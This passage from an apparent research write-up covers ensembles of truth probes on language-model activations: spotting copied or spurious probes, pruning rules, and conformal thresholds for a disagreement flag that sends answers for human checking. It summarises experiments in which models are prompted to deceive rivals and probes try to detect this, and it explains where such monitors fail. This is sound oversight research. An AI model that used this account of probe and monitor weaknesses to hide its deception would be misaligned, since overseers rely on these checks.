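An exact copy never disagrees with its original, so it adds nothing to a flag raised whenever any two candidates disagree. But it does add a vote to the reported answer, and five copies of one probe outvote four different probes. High agreement isn't enough to identify copies, because two 95%-accurate candidates with independent errors agree on 90.5% of statements, almost always because both are right. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) presents methods for detecting strongly dependent classifiers without labels.

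The covariance formula of Parisi and colleagues gives a simple check for shared errors. Write q₁₂ for the covariance between the outputs of candidates 1 and 2. If four candidates err independently, the products q₁₂q₃₄ and q₁₃q₂₄ must be equal, because both contain the same four accuracies. Suppose all four are 80% accurate and half of the statements are true. Each covariance is then 0.36 and each product is about 0.13. If candidates 1 and 2 are copies, q₁₂ is 1 and q₁₂q₃₄ rises to 0.36, while q₁₃q₂₄ stays at 0.13. Repeating the comparison with other candidates in place of 3 and 4 shows which pair shares its errors.

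Testing whether a candidate is spurious requires a guess about what it tracks instead of truth, such as negation, political leaning or the user's opinion. One can then write or collect statements on which that feature and the truth differ. Negated sentences are easy to produce and would have exposed the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues. When nobody has a guess, reading the statements on which the probes disagree may suggest one. In the Alice experiment, a reader would have noticed that these texts were about companies.

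### What a few labels can settle

Twenty labels are enough to identify a probe that performs at chance, but too few to distinguish a good probe from a fairly good one. The table shows the probability that a probe passes each of three cutoffs, assuming the labels are correct and come from a random sample.

| Probe's true accuracy | At least 15 of 20 right | At least 18 of 20 right | At least 54 of 60 right |
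|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1% | 0.02% | Almost never |
| 80% | 80% | 21% | 3.1% |
| 95% | 99.97% | 92.5% | 97.0% |

If a probe must get at least 18 of 20 labels right to count, an 80%-accurate probe passes 21% of the time and a 95%-accurate one fails 7.5% of the time. With five 80%-accurate probes whose errors are independent, at least one passes 68% of the time. Lowering the cutoff to 15 almost eliminates the risk of losing a good probe and still removes 98% of probes that guess at random. Those probes cause the most false alarms, so 15 is the better cutoff for 20 labels.

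A candidate can also fit the labels by luck. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) considers a yes-no feature unrelated to the label. The chance that it takes the same value on all n examples of one class is 2^(1−n), because the first example can have either value and each of the others matches it half the time. The same formula gives the chance that an irrelevant feature fits n true-or-false labels perfectly, if either of its values may mean "true".

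An irrelevant feature has a 1 in 512 chance of fitting ten true/false labels, if getting every label backwards also counts as a fit. But a language model's activations contain many features, and among 1,000 independent irrelevant ones, there is an 86% chance that at least one fits all ten labels. With 20 labels, this falls to 0.2%. These figures apply only to labels that weren't used for training. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any 20 labels it is trained on, whether or not the activations contain anything relevant.

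Adding labels is much less effective at ruling out a feature that usually matches the truth. If the feature matches the truth on 95% of the kind of statements people label, it will fit 20 labels perfectly 36% of the time and 60 labels perfectly 5% of the time. If it always matches the truth on such statements, no number of labels on them can rule it out.

### When the truth coincides with something else

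Jayabahu's secret-bit game is an extreme case. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are identical, so training a probe for either one on these cases produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to one. Two probes were perfect with allies, but with rivals one scored 0.080 for the truth and the other 0.986. The low-scoring probe was therefore a good detector of the prescribed answer, with an AUROC of 0.920.

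Jayabahu trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B under a reference instruction to deceive rivals, reused it under 14 other such instructions, and also trained a new probe for each of the 14. The reused probe's AUROC with rivals stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, while the new probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. But in another test, Jayabahu reused a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals on a task where the model had to work out the bit instead of reading it in the prompt. That probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while new probes trained on the task reached 1.000. So neither reused nor new probes should be excluded in advance.

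A few labels from conversations with rivals would probably be enough to tell the two probes apart, because one of them ranks nearly all of those conversations backwards. Training on both kinds of conversation also solved the problem in the main experiments, but those probes had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers. The prompt also contained the secret bit, so the probes may have read a stored copy of it.

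The remedy requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone. Jayabahu points out that a person monitoring a model may not have any if nobody has yet caught it lying. In that case, both probes should stay in the set.

### Labelling the statements in dispute

We can tell two candidates apart only by statements on which they differ. Suppose one is 95% accurate, another is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent. They differ on 23% of statements, and the better one is right on 83% of those. If we label five disputed statements and keep the candidate that is right on more of them, we pick the better one 96% of the time. A random sample would need about 22 labels to include five disputed statements.

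*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method based on this idea. It trains one neural network with several output layers, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled training data, but training also pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled data towards statistical independence. The method uses independence rather than contradiction because a head that always gives the opposite answer relies on the same feature. The paper's example is a set of photographs in which cows always stand on grass and camels on sand. One head may learn the animal and another the background, and a labelled photograph of a cow in a desert then shows which head to use.

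To choose what to label, DivDis gives each unlabelled example x the score

Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|,

where fᵢ(x) is the prediction of head i and the sum runs over all pairs of heads. People label the examples with the highest scores, and the method keeps the head that gets most of them right. On images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, one label chosen this way was enough to pick the better of two heads, while random labelling needed about 32. Lee and colleagues also derived a guarantee for random labelling. Picking the best of N heads with a failure rate of at most δ takes

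m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ²

labels, where Δ is the difference between the two lowest error rates. With two heads, δ = 5% and Δ = 15 percentage points, m is about 390. This is far more than the 22 in the example above, because the formula has to cover the worst case.

When there are many candidates, the DivDis score favors statements that split them evenly. If k of N confident candidates disagree with the rest, the score is proportional to k(N − k). With ten candidates, an even split scores 25, while a statement on which only one disagrees scores 9. Evenly split statements therefore get labeled first, and a truthful candidate may never be tested on the statements where it alone disagrees, which is where testing it matters most.

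A better way to decide which candidates to prune is to label a few of each one's lone dissents, the statements on which it disagrees with all the others. The table shows the same nine candidates as before, which always agree and are wrong on 4% of statements, with different tenth candidates whose errors are independent of theirs. The last column gives the chance that the tenth candidate is right on at least three out of ten lone dissents.

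| Tenth candidate | Dissents alone on | Right when it dissents | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% of statements | 4% | 0.6% |
| 80% accurate | 22% | 14% | 16% |
| 99% accurate | 5% | 80% | Over 99.9% |

Ten well-chosen labels are therefore more useful here than 20 random ones. The cutoff of three is a choice to keep candidates that catch roughly one error in every three checks, and someone who could make ten checks per error would set it lower. The labels have to be more accurate than those the nine candidates may have learned to imitate. If the original labellers judge these ten statements and repeat their misconception, the truthful candidate will appear wrong on most of them.

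A candidate's score on disputed statements is also a poor measure of its overall accuracy. Two 99%-accurate candidates with independent errors each get only half of their disputes right, so an ordinary accuracy cutoff applied to these scores would remove both. The scores should be used only to compare candidates on the same disputes.

Tests on other classifiers show that choosing disputed examples to label doesn't always help. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, compared ways of finding the best of many models on 26 image and text tasks. They measured the accuracy lost by using the current favourite instead of the best model, added up over the first 100 labels. Labelling the examples on which the models' average prediction was least certain lost less accuracy than random labelling on 12 tasks and more on 14. The uncertainty of the average prediction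 reflects both disagreement between the models and uncertainty they share.

The paper's own method, CODA, estimates how often each model confuses each pair of answers and picks the label expected to be most informative about which model is best. It outperformed every rival on 18 of the 26 tasks, and on more than half of them it found a model within one percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 labels. CODA's starting estimates use the models' consensus as a guide to the right answers. Its two worst failures were on yes-no tasks where one answer was much more common than the other. On one of them, it came to favour a model that always gave the same answer, and lost about six times as much as random labelling. This weakness matters for truth probes because they also give yes-no verdicts, often on unbalanced sets of statements.

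No choice of labels helps if none of the candidates tracks the truth. Lee and colleagues trained classifiers on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird, then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Their method, DivDis, reached 82.4%. When they instead trained two networks independently and chose between them with the same labelling method, accuracy was 36.0%, presumably because both networks had learned the background.

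Later work found that training candidates to differ is less dependable than these results suggest. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested DivDis and a similar method called D-BAT, which trains each new classifier to contradict the earlier ones on unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the misleading feature matched the truth on half of the unlabelled examples, and D-BAT worked best when it matched on none. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best network design or pretraining method instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points.

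Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from training more than two classifiers. They also proved that a varied set of classifiers may not include a good one. For n new examples, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that never agree pairwise on more than half of the examples, yet none beats chance. A varied set of truth probes is therefore useful only if there is another reason to think one of them is good.

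### Pooling hundreds of probes

Instead of removing candidates, one can keep them all and give the better ones more weight. Canavan and colleagues tried this with truth probes on Llama 3.1 models, using datasets that recreate three difficulties of real use:

- Some datasets contained a distracting feature. In pairs of solutions to school maths problems, a professor endorsed one solution at random, or one solution had extra punctuation or a different tense. The political statements differed in leaning as well as accuracy, and the news comments differed in toxicity as well as in the property that the prompt asked about.
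- Others had unbalanced training data. The share of correct maths solutions ranged from 0% to 100%, and the share of safe sequences of computer commands was 50%, 99% or 100%.
- The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no factual answer.

Each ensemble combined 128 or 256 probes in a weighted sum. The probes were either random directions or principal components, which are the directions along which the activations of paired "true" and "false" texts differ most. Canavan and colleagues set the weights in two ways. Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time. A new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples, and −1 if it doesn't. Easy-label weighting tests every probe on simple labelled statements that compare two numbers, and makes its weight proportional to

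exp((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1).

Neither scheme protects a lone truthful probe. Under consensus weighting, if most of the pool tracks a feature unrelated to the truth, the truthful probe agrees with the ensemble about half the time, so its weight is randomly 1 or −1. Under easy-label weighting, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 gets 12 times the weight of one with 0.70, but alongside 255 of the weaker probes it still has less than 5% of the total weight.

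The ensembles helped only partly. On the political statements, ensembles of principal components were the only method that tracked accuracy more closely than political leaning. On the news comments, the distracting feature affected every ensemble. When the prompt was about sexual explicitness, the ensembles' labels matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. In the maths problems, the professor's endorsement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while changes to punctuation and tense mostly lowered it by less than 5 and 2 points, respectively.

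When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, a single probe trained on number comparisons did better than the ensembles on the 70-billion-parameter model. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 at telling safe commands from malicious ones, while no other method got above 0.75. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67, so success on easy labels didn't reliably carry over to the safety task.

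On the maths problems with the professor, Canavan and colleagues rescaled all the scores to have the same variance. This was meant to stop random probes that happen to point along the directions of greatest variation from dominating the sum, but it made the ensembles worse. One possible reason is that rescaling amplifies directions along which the activations hardly vary, and these may carry mostly noise.

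On the mixture of maths and politics, a good method would give political value judgements scores in the middle and spread the maths solutions towards both ends. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the variation in all the scores came from within the maths solutions. This share is close to 100% for an ideal method and 50% for one that scores both kinds of statement alike. Every method that trained without labels on the target task stayed below 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that some methods had learned to tell maths from politics. One prompting method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

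High confidence is therefore a poor reason to keep a candidate. The result also suggests testing for spurious candidates by running each one on value judgements from both sides of politics, which requires no fact-checking. A candidate that confidently rates one side's judgements true and the other's false is probably tracking political leaning, and is worth testing further on factual claims where leaning and accuracy differ.

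### Weights, and accuracy estimates without labels

Weights can also come from trusted labels on the task itself. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) presents Model Selector, a method for finding the best of many classifiers with few labels. Kay and colleagues describe it as multiplying a model's probability of being the best by (1 − ε)/ε for each correct prediction, where ε is a number chosen in advance. In the example with 60 labels, three of them wrong, the imitator matches three more labels than the truthful candidate. With ε = 0.4, the factor is 1.5, so the imitator gets 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as much weight as the truthful candidate. With ε = 0.05, the factor is 19, and the imitator gets nearly 7,000 times as much, which in effect removes the truthful candidate.

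Even mild weights can keep a lone dissenter from raising the flag if the flag depends on them. With nine imitators and one truthful candidate, the truthful one has 10% of an unweighted vote, but only 3% when each imitator has 3.4 times its weight. It is safer to use the weights to choose the reported answer and to raise the flag whenever any remaining candidate contradicts that answer, which preserves the limit on misses.

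Without labels, one can try to estimate each candidate's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. If errors are independent, the covariance formula of Parisi and colleagues implies that a single number per candidate accounts for all the covariances between candidates. This number is proportional to 2π − 1, where π is the candidate's balanced accuracy, so it ranks the candidates by balanced accuracy. In simulations with 100 classifiers and 600 unlabelled examples, the top-ranked classifier was the true best at least 80% of the time, even when a third of the classifiers formed a cartel that tracked an unrelated target.

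The method fails when the cartel is too strong, which depends on both its size and how closely its members agree. Parisi and colleagues proved that, if the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, the ranking follows whichever group has the larger sum of (2π − 1)², where π is each member's accuracy at predicting its own group's target. Six honest candidates with 80% accuracy have a sum of 6 × 0.36 = 2.16. Three spurious candidates that match their own target 95% of the time have a sum of 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. With enough data, the method gives the three spurious candidates all the weight. The weighted vote is then no better than chance, while an ordinary majority vote of the nine would be right on 84% of statements.

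*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints to estimates of this kind. If two categories exclude each other and the classifiers put one item in both, at least one classifier must be wrong. On four real datasets, the paper's estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. For truth probes, the corresponding constraint is that a statement and its negation can't both be true, but a probe for a consistent person's beliefs would also satisfy it.

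Unlabelled agreement is still useful for finding groups. Parisi and colleagues prove that when there is a cartel, explaining the covariances takes two numbers per candidate instead of one. Their real datasets with many poor classifiers also departed from the one-number pattern, so a departure doesn't prove there is a cartel. But it does show where labels would help, because labelling a few statements on which the groups disagree can show which group tracks the truth.

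### A rule for removing, keeping or merging

Nobody seems to have tested a complete pruning rule on truth probes. The rule below follows from the calculations above, and its cutoffs are starting points.

1. **Merge near-copies.** Run every candidate on the new, unlabelled statements. If two of them give the same verdict on all but 0.5%, replace them with the average of their probabilities. If one of the pair was right on 99% of statements, the merged candidate is right on at least 98.5%. The comparison has to use the new statements, because Jayabahu's two probes would have looked like copies on conversations with allies.
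2. **Keep candidates that rarely dissent alone.** Count the statements on which each remaining candidate is the only dissenter. A candidate that dissents alone on 1% of statements adds at most ten checks per 1,000, so there is little to gain from removing it. Merging has to come first, because a guesser with an exact copy never dissents alone.
3. **Test the others on their lone dissents.** Check ten of them by the most reliable means available, and remove the candidate if it is right on fewer than three. After each removal, count again, since two bad candidates sometimes dissent together and hide each other.
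4. **Give a suspected spurious group one vote.** If several candidates seem to track the same feature, let them count as one in the reported answer, but leave each of them free to raise the flag. Remove them only if labels on statements where the feature and the truth differ show that they follow the feature. If no such labels exist, keep them.

A low score on ordinary trusted labels justifies removing a candidate only if the score is close to what random directions achieve and someone has rechecked the labels the candidate contradicts. The threshold should be set using different labels from those used to select candidates, because the remaining candidates were selected for doing well on those labels.

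## Setting the threshold with few trusted labels

The threshold is the disagreement score above which an answer is flagged. Lowering it catches more wrong answers but also flags more right ones for people to check. A user can choose the threshold to meet a target false-alarm rate, to produce a fixed number of checks, or to balance the effort of checking against the harm from errors. These options need very different numbers of trusted labels.

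### What to hold fixed

If the number of checks is fixed, the threshold can be set without labels, although orienting the candidates still requires them. Someone with time for 100 checks can rank 1,000 new statements by disagreement score and check the top 100. If statements arrive one at a time, the threshold can be the score that 10% of an earlier unlabelled batch exceeded. When the earlier batch and the new one each contain 1,000 statements from the same source, the number of new statements flagged will fall between about 74 and 126 in 95% of cases.

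This method controls the amount of work but not the number of false alarms or missed errors. If all 1,000 reported answers are right, all 100 checks are false alarms. If 300 are wrong, at least 200 errors are missed.

With a target false-alarm rate, the workload depends on how many statements arrive. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. A false-alarm rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts, and a rate of 1.5% sends about 750.

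One could set a target for the miss rate instead. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, did this for two programs that detect fire in camera images. At the usual threshold of 0.5, one program missed 17.3% of the images that showed fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Setting each threshold from labelled fire and smoke images brought both miss rates to a 5% target, with false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of the other images. A 1% target raised false alarms to between 6.7% and 21.9%. Sandireddy attributes this to some images of fire or smoke producing no detection at all. No threshold can catch those, so meeting a strict target requires catching nearly all the others.

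Truth probes have the same problem when every candidate confidently makes the same error. Setting a threshold to limit the miss rate also requires labelled wrong answers, which are scarce. A 5% limit requires at least 19 of them, which means labelling about 190 randomly chosen answers if 10% of reported answers are wrong. Limiting the false-alarm rate is usually more practical because it requires only labelled right answers.

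Comparing the harm from missed errors with the effort of checking can show whether the flag is worth using at all. In the made-up counts from the start, 100 of 1,000 reported answers were wrong, and the flag caught 60 of them with 150 checks. Suppose a missed error is as bad as doing C checks, and a check always corrects the error. The total loss, measured in checks, is then 100C for checking nothing, 150 + 40C for following the flag, and 1,000 for checking everything. Following the flag gives the lowest loss if C is between 2.5 and about 21.

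A statement is worth checking whenever the chance that its reported answer is wrong exceeds 1/C, so in principle costs also determine the threshold, but a few labels can't give a precise estimate of that chance. If 12 labelled statements have probability gaps between 0.3 and 0.5, and two of their reported answers are wrong, the estimated chance of error is 17%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 48%. For C = 10, the cut-off is 10%, which falls inside that interval, so the labels don't settle whether such statements are worth checking. It is easier to use costs to choose a target false-alarm rate and then find the threshold that meets it.

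### The conformal rule

Conformal prediction methods set thresholds by ranking labelled examples. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains the general version. For a flag, the labelled examples are n statements whose reported answers are known to be right, ranked from smallest to largest disagreement score.

Suppose the next right answer comes from the same pool, so that the n + 1 scores are exchangeable and every order of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score has the same chance of landing in each of n + 1 places. It exceeds the k-th smallest labelled score if it lands in one of the top n + 1 − k places, which has probability

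(n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).

This is at most the target rate α when k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). The lowest threshold that meets the target is therefore the labelled score with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The flag goes up when a new score is above this one.

For a 5% target and 19 right answers, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. With 18 right answers, k is still 19, but there is no nineteenth score, so the only threshold that guarantees the target is one that never raises the flag. Similarly, a 10% target needs at least nine right answers and a 1% target needs at least 99.

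The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds even if the candidates' probabilities are badly calibrated. Poor calibration can make the flag catch fewer errors, but it doesn't raise the average false-alarm rate above the target.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of labels that someone might have drawn, and a particular set can give a much worse threshold. With 19 right answers, the true rate exceeds 10% if none of the 19 scores falls among the highest 10% of right-answer scores, which has probability 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. The true rate exceeds 5% in 38% of draws.

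*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that buys one expensive dataset and uses it to set up a detector. A guarantee that holds on average over many companies with different datasets may not be enough for this company, because an unlucky dataset would give it too many false alarms for as long as it used the detector.

The true rate of false alarms follows a beta distribution. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) explains this for the complement, the share of cases within the limit. Counting false alarms on new statements adds a second source of chance variation, a point *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) makes about testing such methods. Eight false alarms among the next 100 right answers therefore aren't enough to show whether the threshold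 is too low or the result is due to chance.

### A guarantee for the threshold in use

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, offer a stricter rule. It limits the chance δ that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the target. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n labelled scores, that chance is at most

v(k) = Σ C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ,

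where the sum runs from j = k to n, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. This is the probability that at least k of the labelled scores fall in the lowest 1 − α of all right-answer scores. The rule picks the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ.

The largest score gives v(n) = (1 − α)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, this must be no more than 0.05, and 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 while 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.049. The rule therefore needs at least 59 right answers, compared with 19 for the conformal rule. It needs 45 for 90% confidence in a 5% limit and 29 for 95% confidence in a 10% limit. (The paper prints these last two figures the wrong way round.)

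Tong and colleagues also tested the obvious method of choosing the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of the labelled examples that should not be flagged. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets, each with about 500 such examples. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true rate of wrong flags below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

The table compares the conformal rule with the stricter one, using a 5% target and, for the stricter rule, 95% confidence.

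| Right answers | Conformal threshold | Chance its true rate exceeds 5% | Chance its true rate exceeds 10% | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest score | 38% | 13.5% | None possible |
| 59 | Third largest | 43% | 5.7% | Largest |
| 72 | Third largest | 30% | 2.1% | Largest |
| 199 | Tenth largest | 46% | 0.4% | Fifth largest |

With more labels, the conformal rule is very unlikely to give a true rate above 10%, but the chance of exceeding 5% stays fairly close to one half. This is because the rule sets the average rate as close to 5% as possible, so the true rate is slightly above 5% nearly as often as it is below.

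### One threshold for any number of candidates

Both rules treat the disagreement score as a single number, so they need no separate correction for the number of candidates. If adding five candidates widens the probability gap on right answers, it also widens the gap on the labelled right answers, and the threshold rises with it.

*Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023) studies this for several conformal tests run at once. The method ranks each labelled example on every test, keeps only the example's highest rank, and sets the cut-offs from those highest ranks. Because each example is scored on all the tests, the cut-offs account for any correlation between the tests. If the tests are perfectly correlated, the cut-offs are the same as for a single test, whereas the Bonferroni correction would still divide the target by the number of tests.

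Dividing the target among several tests also requires more labels. Testing each of the 45 pairs among ten candidates at 5%/45 would require at least 899 right answers under the conformal rule. A single threshold on the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten probabilities requires 19.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate*, use the same approach to look for unusual records in tables of data, such as fraudulent payments. Several detectors score each record, and a coordinating program combines their scores, giving less weight to detectors that disagree confidently without good evidence. To control false positives, Wang and Li put a conformal threshold on the final combined score. They express it as a p-value,

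p = (1 + number of labelled normal scores at least as high as the new one)/(n + 1),

and label a record as unusual if p is at most α. For a disagreement flag, the labelled right answers take the place of the normal records. The p-value isn't the probability that the reported answer is right. It shows how rare such a high score is among right answers. With 72 of them it can't fall below 1/73, or 1.4%, so no threshold based on these labels can guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate.

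If the candidates or the combining formula change, the new threshold can be set with the same trusted labels, as long as those labels didn't influence the change.

### Spending 120 labels

Suppose people have time to label 120 statements. They might use 40 for orientation and pruning and keep 80 for setting the threshold. Of the 40, ten could be random statements for orienting the candidates' majority vote, and 30 could be statements on which one of three suspect candidates disagrees with all the others, to check whether it is right. The 80 should be a random sample of the statements on which the flag will be used, and nobody should look at their labels until the candidates and the score are final.

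There are too few trusted labels for Platt scaling, which needs at least 100 labels set aside for it. Instead, the candidate probes' scores can stay on a scale fitted to their training data or be converted to ranks.

Suppose 72 of the 80 reported answers turn out to be right. For a 5% target, the conformal rule gives k = ⌈73 × 0.95⌉ = 70, so the threshold is the third-largest of the 72 scores. The stricter rule requires the largest score, because the second-largest would leave a 12% chance of a true rate above 5%. It allows the second-largest only with 93 or more right answers.

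| | Conformal rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Third-largest score | Largest score |
| Labelled right answers flagged | 2 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Average false-alarm rate | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Chance the true rate exceeds 5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Chance the true rate exceeds 10% | 2.1% | 0.05% |

The higher threshold catches fewer errors. Tong and colleagues generated artificial data from two bell curves with centres two standard deviations apart. If the disagreement scores of right and wrong answers followed these curves, a threshold at the third-largest score would catch about 58% of errors on average, and one at the largest score would catch about 36%. Bates and colleagues likewise found that stronger guarantees sometimes make a detector less sensitive.

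The conformal threshold is usually the better choice for truth probes, since an unnecessary check tends to do less harm than a missed error. It also gives 98% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 10%, which may be enough. The stricter rule makes sense when people have almost no time for extra checks.

The number of right answers depends on how accurate the candidates' majority is. If only 55 of the 80 reported answers were right, the conformal rule would still work, but the stricter rule could not give 95% confidence in a 5% limit.

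*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) puts both rules on one grid. With 72 right answers, the average false-alarm rate can only be a multiple of 1/73, such as 1.4%, 2.7%, 4.1% or 5.5%. The method finds the highest rate on the grid that satisfies the user's limit and desired confidence. Zwart also recommends estimating how many alarms to expect in a batch of a given size. With the third-largest score as the threshold, the next 100 right answers will produce about four false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about three. If the true rate were known to be 4.1%, the standard deviation would be about two.

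### How many errors the flag catches

Neither rule gives any information about misses. The only evidence about them comes from the eight labelled statements whose reported answers were wrong. If seven of those eight score above the conformal threshold, the estimated catch rate is 7/8, or 87.5%, but eight statements are too few for a reliable estimate.

The Clopper–Pearson method, which Zwart also uses, gives an interval without relying on a large sample. The lower end of the 95% interval is the catch rate at which seven or more catches out of eight would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which seven or fewer would happen that rarely. Here the interval runs from 47% to 99.7%. If 100 of the next 1,000 reported answers are wrong, the flag could miss anywhere from almost none of them to 53.

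Even if the flag caught all eight wrong answers, the interval for its catch rate would run from 63% to 100%. Estimating a catch rate near 87.5% to within ten percentage points would take more than 40 wrong answers, which means labeling more than 400 randomly chosen answers.

Zwart's procedure, Calibrate-and-Audit, sets the threshold with one set of labels and measures performance with another, so that the threshold isn't tested on the examples it was fitted to. Here the 72 right answers were used for both. The conformal rule put the threshold at their third-largest score, so exactly two of them would be flagged however good or bad the flag is. The eight wrong answers didn't affect the threshold, so they give a fair estimate of the catch rate, unless someone chooses between the two rules by which one catches more of them.

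### Ties and vote counts

The ranking argument relied on no two scores being equal. That is rarely a problem for probability gaps, but vote counts often tie. With five candidates, the only useful settings are to flag any dissent or to require two dissenters. If each candidate is independently wrong on 5% of statements, these settings give false-alarm rates of about 22.5% and 2.1%, so neither comes close to a target of 5% or 10%.

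Ties can also make the conformal rule sensitive to a single label. Suppose that of the 72 right answers, 56 have no dissenter, 14 have one and two have two. The third-largest score is then one dissenter, so the flag goes up when there are two. If one of the 14 had a second dissenter, the third-largest score would be two. No statement could exceed that, so the flag would never go up, though the false-alarm guarantee would still hold.

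Bista and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked language models to rate how likely an email was to be phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, thresholds tuned on a validation set let Claude's rate reach 4.0%. The conformal rule lowered it to 0.8%, but the share of unwanted emails caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the nearest safe value gave a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%.

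Two remedies raised the share caught on GPT-4o. The first was to add randomness to the model's ratings and average several of them. Averaging three random ratings instead of using one increased the number of different scores from 33 to 105 and the share caught from 28.5% to 73.2%, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% in both cases. The second, breaking ties at random, raised the share caught to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw, and two runs disagreed on 7.0% of emails. With random tie-breaking, a user would have trouble explaining why one statement was flagged and another with the same votes wasn't.

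The probes' probabilities offer a better way to break ties, because they contain more information than the verdicts. If the verdicts are split, the score can be 1 plus the probability gap. If they are unanimous, it can be 1 minus the least confident candidate's probability for the reported answer. The four invented statements then score 1.81 (S3), 1.07 (S1), 0.40 (S2) and 0.07 (S4), which is the order recommended earlier for checking them. Ties are then rare, so the threshold can come close to any target that the number of labels allows.

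### Why pruning and the threshold need different labels

Using the same labels to prune the candidates and to set the threshold makes the flag look better than it is. Suppose someone considers ten ways of pruning, and each gives a flag with a true false-alarm rate of 8%. On 72 right answers, each flag has a 16% chance of raising three or fewer false alarms, which is a measured rate below 5%. If the ten results were independent, the chance that at least one flag looked this good would be 83%. In practice the ten flags would share many candidates, so the bias would be smaller but in the same direction.

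Liang, Zhu and Barber measured this bias in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024), for methods that predict a range of values instead of a single one. They used the same 500 labelled protein examples to choose the model with the narrowest ranges out of 400 and to calibrate those ranges. The ranges were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time but did so only 88.1%. In simulations with 100 labelled examples, the shortfall was much larger and grew with the number of models.

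Splitting the labels between choosing and calibrating restored the figure to 90.2% but made the ranges about 6% wider. Liang and colleagues also offer a method that needs no split. It includes the new example in the selection step, so the labelled examples and the new one influence the choice equally. Because the selection must be repeated for every new case, this works when a program makes the selection but doesn't suit pruning in which people look up disputed statements and use their judgement.

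*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) gives a formula for how bad reuse can get. Suppose u of the labelled examples have already influenced the score, f are fresh, and the threshold is the r-th smallest score of them all. In the worst case, a new right answer stays at or below the threshold with an average probability of only

max(r − u, 0)/(f + 1).

Suppose someone sets the threshold with all 120 labels. Of these, 108 have right reported answers, and 36 of those 108 had already influenced the pruning. The conformal rule picks the 104th smallest score. In the worst case, the probability that a right answer goes unflagged is (104 − 36)/73, or 93.2%, so the average false-alarm rate could be 6.8% instead of 5%. The worst case occurs if pruning removed the candidates that dissented on the 36 reused statements and so lowered all 36 statements' scores. If all 108 had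 influenced the pruning, the formula gives zero, so there is no guarantee.

The simplest protection is to split the labels, using some to prune the candidates and the rest to set the threshold. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) similarly chooses a score with one pool of data and calibrates it on an independent sample. When labels are very scarce, it may be better to skip most of the pruning than to reuse the threshold labels. A weak candidate left in the set raises the threshold, so the flag catches fewer cases, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

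### Labels chosen because the candidates disagreed

Labelling disputed statements is a good way to compare candidate probes, but a threshold set from those labels will be wrong. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) notes that selecting examples breaks the exchangeability between the labelled examples and new ones.

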